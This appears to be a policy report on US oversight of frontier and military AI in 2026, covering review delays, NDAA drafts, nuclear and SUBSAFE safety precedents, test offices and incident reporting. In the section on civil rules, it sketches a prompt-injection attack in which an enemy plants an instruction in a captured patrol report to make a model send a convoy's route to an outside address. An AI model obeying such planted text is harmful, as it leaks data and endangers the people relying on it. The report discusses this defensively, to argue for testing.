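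The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws and create a federal framework. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that provides for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. A federal law of that kind could do more than California's. But if Congress suspended the state laws and left the federal rules voluntary, it would remove the few enforceable duties developers have.

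### Whether rules cost the country its lead

How much a 30-day review would shorten the American lead over China depends on what the developer does during those 30 days. If its researchers carry on with the next model, every release comes a month later than it would have, but the lead shrinks by a month only once. That is between 8 and 16 percent of the lead if it is six to twelve months, as Emil Michael estimated. If each review stops all work and the company releases three models a year, it loses three months every year, and a six-month lead is gone after two years. Trump's order asks for access to a finished or nearly finished model and does not stop research, so a single one-month loss is more realistic.

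The export ban was more disruptive. Paying customers lost access to two models without warning, and critics told NDTV Profit that the ban gave Chinese developers valuable time to catch up. This is evidence that government intervention can be damaging. But the ban was an improvised use of a law written for other purposes, by an administration that opposes heavy regulation. A published standard might have let Anthropic fix the flaw before launch. It might also have given officials a routine way to delay models over minor flaws, which David Sacks, then a White House adviser, feared an overzealous testing process would do.

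Reviews can also endanger the lead by creating a new target for spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government will hold sensitive details about several companies' models in one place. Their theft could shrink the lead more than any 30-day delay would. But rules that make developers protect their weights help to preserve the lead, and Biden's order had at least asked developers how they protected them.

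Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the June order an important step. Their approval is weak evidence that such reviews are a light burden, because large companies can absorb costs that would hurt smaller rivals, and none of them wants a quarrel with the government, a major customer. Nobody has yet measured how much of American developers' time the reviews take. The known rules are light enough that the burden is probably small, but the same can't be assumed of a mandatory licence that could let officials hold back a model for as long as they had doubts.

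### What civil rules do for the military

The Pentagon buys versions of models that companies also sell to banks and hospitals, so it can benefit when a civil rule makes the common model safer. For example, an enemy could plant an instruction in a captured patrol report for Lantern to send the convoy's route to an outside address, the kind of hijacking that CAISI tested on DeepSeek. If a civil test pushes Lantern's maker to cut the success rate of such attacks from 5 percent to 1 percent, the Army gets the improvement without paying for it. The Army would benefit in the same way from better protection against weight theft and better monitoring for agents that exceed their authority.

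Other civilian safeguards are less useful to soldiers, who may need a model to do things its public version should refuse. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer might reasonably build a separate military model with fewer refusals. A test of the civilian version would then be weaker evidence about the Army's version.

The argument that civil rules improve military AI therefore works best for security and control, where enemies and criminals exploit the same weaknesses. It does not extend to military tasks such as assessing bridges, for which the Army still has to test AI itself. Now that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, even the security benefit depends on whether officials pass them to the people who write the contracts.

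### When the regulator needs the product

The NSA has the sharpest conflict of interest. It decides which models are so dangerously good at hacking that they need review, and it also hacks foreign networks itself. Suppose Lantern finds 100 unknown flaws in a common type of router. As a regulator, the government should want the manufacturer to fix them all before criminals find them, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a few for its own use. Semafor thinks the main purpose of the secret framework is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack as well as defence. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, which favours fixing flaws over keeping them for attacks. But the order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and left the choice of covered models with the NSA.

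Michael is in a similar position on the Super Intelligence Force. He helps oversee companies whose models the Pentagon wants within 30 days of release, and he wrote the risk memorandum against one of them. Commerce tests American models while promoting them abroad. These dual roles matter even if the officials act in good faith, because anyone who needs a model soon has a reason to accept a doubtful test result.

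The conflict can also make a regulator too harsh. An agency can use a safety review to punish a supplier that refused its contract terms, or to favour a competitor. Some officials thought the White House had removed Burns from CAISI because of its feud with Anthropic. The export ban on Anthropic came three months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. This does not prove retaliation, since a trusted partner had reported a real flaw and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month as the ban. The ban also took a model away from agencies that wanted it, so the government does not always put its needs as a customer first.

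TechTarget expects that companies with federal contracts may have to join the voluntary reviews as an unofficial requirement. This could give the government useful leverage that Congress has not provided. But the government could easily apply an unwritten condition to one supplier and waive it for another. It also helps decide which customers get a new model first, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing these trusted partners.

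Because the reviews are secret, outsiders can't tell how much any of this has affected the results. If the NSA cleared Astra quickly, that could mean that OpenAI had made it safe or that the agency was eager to use it. Publishing the number of models reviewed, the time each review took and how often officials asked for changes would not reveal any test questions, and it would let Congress compare those figures with what the agencies later bought.

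## Institutions that could manage the trade-off

By early December 2026 the House and Senate had almost finished negotiating the NDAA for fiscal 2027, and both chambers had drafted rules for military AI. The House wanted the Pentagon to deliver new models quickly and collect reports of failures. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted legal limits on autonomous weapons and independent tests of them. Under any of these rules, someone will have to decide whether each new version of a model is fit for soldiers to use. The drafts involve only some of the bodies that could decide this.

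### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defense bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee approved its own draft six days later by 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July over the war with Iran, and the full House passed its version on 22 July almost entirely along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the House vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk gives 219 to 206.

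Staff began merging the two drafts in September. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step that would let the NDAA pass together with a stopgap funding bill before federal money ran out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported him saying that the text of a deal might come out that weekend. The final wording on AI was not yet public. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described enactment as likely, though the senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether President Trump would sign the bill.

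The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models a statutory objective. The Pentagon's AI office would create standard procedures for checking, authorizing and installing models, and a registry of each model's versions and performance. Existing testing rules would still apply. The office would also have to measure how long each step takes. If this were the only AI provision, Congress would therefore learn about delays sooner than about errors.

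A separate programme would collect reports of errors. Pentagon staff would have to report promptly when an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or performed much worse than it should in realistic conditions. They would also have to report near misses and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

The House also wants the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within a year to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, even if the AI controls no weapon. The revised directive would cover Lantern, which the current one does not, even though officers use Lantern's advice to choose targets.

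The Senate committee's draft has more detail on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of it to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The draft also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It keeps the directive's undefined phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but adds things a reviewer can check, such as whether an operator can stop the weapon. It would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

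| | House draft | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The revised policy must identify who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force | "Appropriate levels" become a legal duty, with commanders ultimately responsible |
| Intervention | Left to the revised policy | Operators can supervise and stop the system, and a fail-safe allows manual control |
| Testing | Existing rules apply; the revised policy must cover testing and rapid rechecks | The Pentagon's independent test office checks systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt |
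| Records | A registry of model versions | Data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports, protection for people who report, power to require fixes | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No ban in the AI sections | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |
| New models | Aim to deploy within 30 days of public release | No equivalent target |

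The two drafts are mostly compatible, so negotiators could combine the Senate's tests with the House's incident programme. Neither would fully settle the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because the Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

### Nuclear weapons and SUBSAFE

For decades, the United States has kept strict safety rules for other dangerous military systems. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps. An engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

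In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of a nuclear weapon detonating by accident to be below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a fire or crash. Engineers could not prove by testing that a weapon met these limits, since 95 percent confidence in the second would take about 3 million crashes without a detonation. They instead built barriers simple enough to analyse. A "strong link" keeps electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular signal, and a "weak link" fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

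These measures took time to adopt and reduced performance. An explosive that is much less likely to go off in an accident carries about two thirds as much energy per pound as the more sensitive kind, so a warhead that uses it is heavier. The Navy chose the sensitive kind for its W88 warhead to preserve the missile's range and payload. In 1990, 22 years after the Pentagon set the limits, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half the stockpile had the modern electrical barriers and about a quarter had the safer explosive.

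The Pentagon's official list contains 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, though two scattered plutonium, one in Spain and one in Greenland. Most happened before the 1968 limits, so earlier designs and luck also helped prevent a nuclear explosion.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a clearer record. The submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing 129 people. Before the dive, a shipyard had checked some of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14 percent below standard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 of about 3,000 were below standard. As with Patriot, the equipment went into service even though a test had found a problem.

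SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and let the submarine surface. The Navy needs documents showing that each part's design, material, workmanship and tests meet the standard. The manager responsible for delivering the submarine on time can excuse a defect only if engineers outside the manager's control agree. A separate safety office audits both the manager and the engineers.

The programme also slowed the Navy down. Published accounts say that the full work lengthened some overhauls from 9 months to as many as 36. But the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but the early boats were primitive, so the three lost between 1945 and 1963 are a fairer comparison. At that rate, one every six years, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. It has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion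 lacked full certification because the Navy had shortened its overhaul to get it back to sea. The cause of the sinking remains disputed, and the Navy doubts that SUBSAFE would have prevented it.

AI that changes every month is harder to certify than a valve. A valve that passed inspection last year is still the same valve, but retraining can change a model's answers on subjects its developer didn't mean to affect. By the end of a 36-month certification, the model in use would be 36 versions newer than the one certified. An enemy also looks for inputs that fool the current version, whereas the water pressure on a valve at a given depth doesn't change.

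The Army could still use the SUBSAFE approach for the safeguards around the model. The switch that stops a weapon, the list of places it may not strike and the log of its decisions change slowly, and engineers can test them thoroughly. The model itself would need quicker tests for each version. The safeguards also have limits. A no-strike list, for example, does not protect a school that nobody has added to it.

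### Review inside the department

The senior officials who review weapons under Directive 3000.09 should catch any that commanders cannot control or whose designers have not planned realistic tests. They can see classified data and refuse approval, which few outsiders can do.

There is little public evidence of how well these reviews work. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has tried to find out more. The NDAA for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. The NDAA for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and to give the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues propose a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

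Internal review of AI models is also slow. The NDAA for 2026 gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing models, and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. A supplier that updates its model monthly would release about 24 versions between the law's enactment and the January 2028 deadline. Only systems with at least 500 users a year can count as major, so the team would not have to assess a specialized tool used by a few dozen targeting officers.

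Internal review can work, although critics can fairly object that the reviewers work for officials who want the system. SUBSAFE is also an internal programme, and it has worked because the people who judge a submarine's safety are not responsible for its delivery date. Hegseth's memorandum does not separate these roles in the AI office, which must both deliver models within 30 days and measure how quickly projects deploy.

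### An independent test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, can find problems in how people and machines work together, such as a crew that cannot catch the computer's errors. But its tests help only if somebody acts on the results, as the Patriot case showed.

The Senate committee would make this office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon has shrunk the office. An assessor who spends two weeks on each version can keep up with two systems that change monthly. Forty assessors doing nothing else could keep up with 80 such systems, fewer than the 110 or so programmes on the Pentagon's fast purchasing route. The House's proposed regional test sites would add places to test, but not people to judge the results.

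Hegseth's complaint about delay is partly justified, because extra testing could add months if assessors joined only at the end. If they helped design the tests from the start, they could use the same trials and add perhaps two weeks for an update. This estimate assumes Congress restores enough staff, because a small office legally required to approve everything would cause the delays Hegseth feared.

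### Civilian tests before purchase

Some faults, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, affect every customer. CAISI, which measured that weakness in DeepSeek's models, could test for it once for all agencies.

The government could make up for CAISI's lack of formal power by using its position as a buyer. Agencies could require a recent CAISI report before buying a model, and reuse these reports as they already do with security assessments of cloud services. This would need contract terms more than new powers over the whole industry. A company that sold only to the public could still refuse to be tested. The tests might take up to 30 days, but most of that time would overlap with the developer's own checks before release.

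The Army would still have to test systems on military tasks itself, but civilian testers could screen out weak candidates first. Keeping those testers independent would be harder, because the White House has already stopped CAISI from publishing. Sending every report directly to the buyer and to Congress would make bad results harder to suppress.

### Limits in statute

Unlike a directive or a presidential memorandum, a statute would protect a safeguard from the next change of policy. Congress would write the limits and could enforce them through its control of funding, while the Pentagon would apply them. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet its objectives.

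The ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is the easiest case, because it would not delay anything the Pentagon says it wants to do and a mistake could be irreversible. But it is narrower than it sounds. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also banning the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out. The ban also would not apply if a faulty early-warning model led a president to order a launch, since a human would still have made the decision.

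Detailed laws on fast-changing weapons may become obsolete. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress let the rules expire after one or two years, which would force it to update them. But a dispute over another subject could then block their renewal and end the safeguards, just as the dispute over the war with Iran nearly stalled the whole NDAA in 2026. Congress could make the basic duties permanent, such as keeping the ability to stop a weapon, and let only the technical details expire.

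The Senate draft also does not address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. Officials might use the waiver to avoid the new duties, but without it, a commander facing a new threat could be denied a useful weapon because a required test had not been done. Congress could keep the waiver but limit how long it lasts and bar its use to waive the requirement that the weapon can be stopped.

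### Incident reporting

A reporting programme addresses a common kind of failure, where information held by one part of an organization does not reach another part that needs it. This failure contributed to the Patriot shootings and reportedly to the Minab school strike.

The House would put one Pentagon official in charge of collecting reports, looking for patterns and sending alerts. In the most serious cases, which need a response across the department, the unit would have to stop using the system until somebody confirmed that the fix was in place. In lesser cases, the official could order retests or restrictions. Congress would get an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031.

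A reporting programme adds no delay before fielding, and civil aviation offers good evidence that people report mistakes if they trust it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, and has received more than two million. Pilots send them to NASA partly because it cannot take away their licences. The House draft protects people who report in good faith from punishment based on the report alone, but it leaves the programme inside the department that employs them, so an officer who wants a promotion may still stay silent about a system her commander likes.

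Reports also come only after something has gone wrong, or nearly has, so the first report of a rare and catastrophic fault comes too late. This makes them a poor substitute for testing, but a good way to find out what the tests missed. Congress should expect the number of reports to rise at first. If it takes the increase as proof that the systems are getting worse, units will learn to report less.

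### Interchangeable suppliers and government models

The trouble with replacing Claude suggests that the Army should keep a second supplier's model ready. Contracting officers would have to require common data formats and regular practice at switching. Keeping a second model ready would add little delay after the first installation but would roughly double the testing.

Two models may still fail on the same cases, because developers train them on similar data. If each is wrong in 2 percent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 case in 2,500. If half of each model's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong in 1 case in 100, or 25 times as often. The Army can measure this overlap by testing both models on the same cases, and should choose a pair with little overlap even if neither model is the best on its own.

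The government could also build its own model or run a supplier's model on its own computers. It would then control updates, and if it trained the model, it could also inspect the training data. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget. That is 4,600 times CAISI's yearly budget. The money was part of a separate spending package that Congress looked unlikely to pass in November.

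A frontier model requires skilled researchers as well as computers, and the government would struggle to match what developers pay them. Its model might be years late and then fall behind. But the model would not need to be the best if its main purpose were to keep a headquarters working when a commercial model failed. The Energy Department's laboratories have designed nuclear weapons for decades, so a government-owned institution can do advanced work in secret. A drawback of this secrecy is that no outside company could warn that the model was unsuitable if the government built, tested and used it itself.

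The government can run a commercial model on its own computers, as the Pentagon has already done with Claude. This is cheaper than training a model and gives the government control over updates, but it still needs the supplier for the next version.

### The options compared

The delays below are rough estimates for a working system with enough staff.

| Option | Main failure it addresses | Who runs it | Added delay | Evidence | Main weakness |
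|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department review | Weapons that commanders cannot control | Senior Pentagon officials | Weeks to months for a new weapon | Little public record; SUBSAFE supports a separated version | Reviewers may want the system |
| Independent test office | Systems that fail with real users or enemies | Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Months for a new weapon, about two weeks for an update | Patriot and decades of weapons tests | Too few staff |
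| Civilian tests before purchase | Security faults common to all users | CAISI or a successor | Up to 30 days, partly in parallel | DeepSeek evaluation | Cannot judge military tasks |
| Limits in statute | Safeguards that officials can revoke | Congress, through the Pentagon | None for permitted uses | Rescission of the 2024 memorandum | Details go out of date |
| Incident reporting | Known faults that other units never hear about | A designated Pentagon official | None before use | Aviation reports; Minab and Patriot | Acts after the event |
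| Interchangeable suppliers | Withdrawal, lock-in and bad updates | Contracting officers and units | Little after installation | Replacement of Claude | Models may share errors |
| Government models | Dependence on private developers | The Pentagon or national laboratories | Years to build one, little to host one | Claude on government networks | Cost and loss of an outside check |

Incident reporting is the cheapest measure to start, and the nuclear ban costs almost nothing. Independent testing would probably prevent more harm than either, but only if Congress funds it. Having several suppliers and a government model helps continuity more than safety, because the Army can switch models without interruption but the replacement may also be unreliable.

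### A targeting aid that changes every month

Suppose the Army buys a targeting aid built on Lantern. The aid reads intelligence reports and proposes targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. The supplier issues a new version every month. All the figures are invented.

Army units receive 1,000 strike proposals a month. The April version is wrong about five of them, usually because the site has changed. Officers reject four of the five, so one strike a month hits the wrong place. The May version is faster, but it often uses an old database entry instead of a recent photograph, and it is wrong about 20 proposals a month. Officers still reject four out of five of the wrong proposals, so the number of wrong strikes rises to four.

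Under department review alone, the aid counts as semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review. The AI office checks the May version for security and asks it a standard set of questions, none of which involves a site that has changed. The version passes, and units start using it in June. Officers in several brigades reject strange proposals, but nobody counts the rejections. At the end of September a strike destroys a clinic, investigators find the fault, and the Army goes back to the April version. By then the Army has made 12 more wrong strikes in four months than it would have made with the April version.

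Now suppose the independent test office keeps 600 past cases with known answers, including some buildings that have changed use, and never shows them to the supplier. The April version would get about three wrong and the May version about 12. If the office holds back any version with more than seven errors, it has about a 91 percent chance of stopping one as bad as May's. It would wrongly hold back a version as good as April's about 1 percent of the time, or once in seven years of monthly updates.

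The test takes two weeks, so it fits within the 30-day target. Delays do not accumulate, because the testers finish before the next version arrives. If the test took six weeks, the office would need a second team or have to skip some versions.

The May version still has a 9 percent chance of passing the test. If it passes, officers reject about 16 wrong proposals in June. If they report a quarter of them, the incident office receives four reports instead of the usual one, and the registry shows that all four came from the new version. The office alerts every unit and orders a return to the April version by the end of the month. The Army has then made three extra wrong strikes instead of 12. The average is about 0.3 extra wrong strikes when the cases in which the test stops the May version are included.

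These results depend on which test cases are chosen. If none of the 600 involved a changed building, the version would almost certainly pass, and the Army would have to rely on incident reports. The test office therefore needs to turn each reported failure into new test cases. It should also check whether officers still reject four out of five wrong proposals, since that share may fall as they get used to the aid.

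A two-week wait can also be too long. If the enemy introduced a decoy that only the newest version could recognize, soldiers might die during the wait. A named official could then let a few units use that version for up to 30 days while the test continued, with notice to Congress. The Navy cut Scorpion's overhaul short because it needed the submarine at sea, and commanders will usually have a similar reason to skip the wait. The rule should therefore also limit how many versions in a row can skip it.
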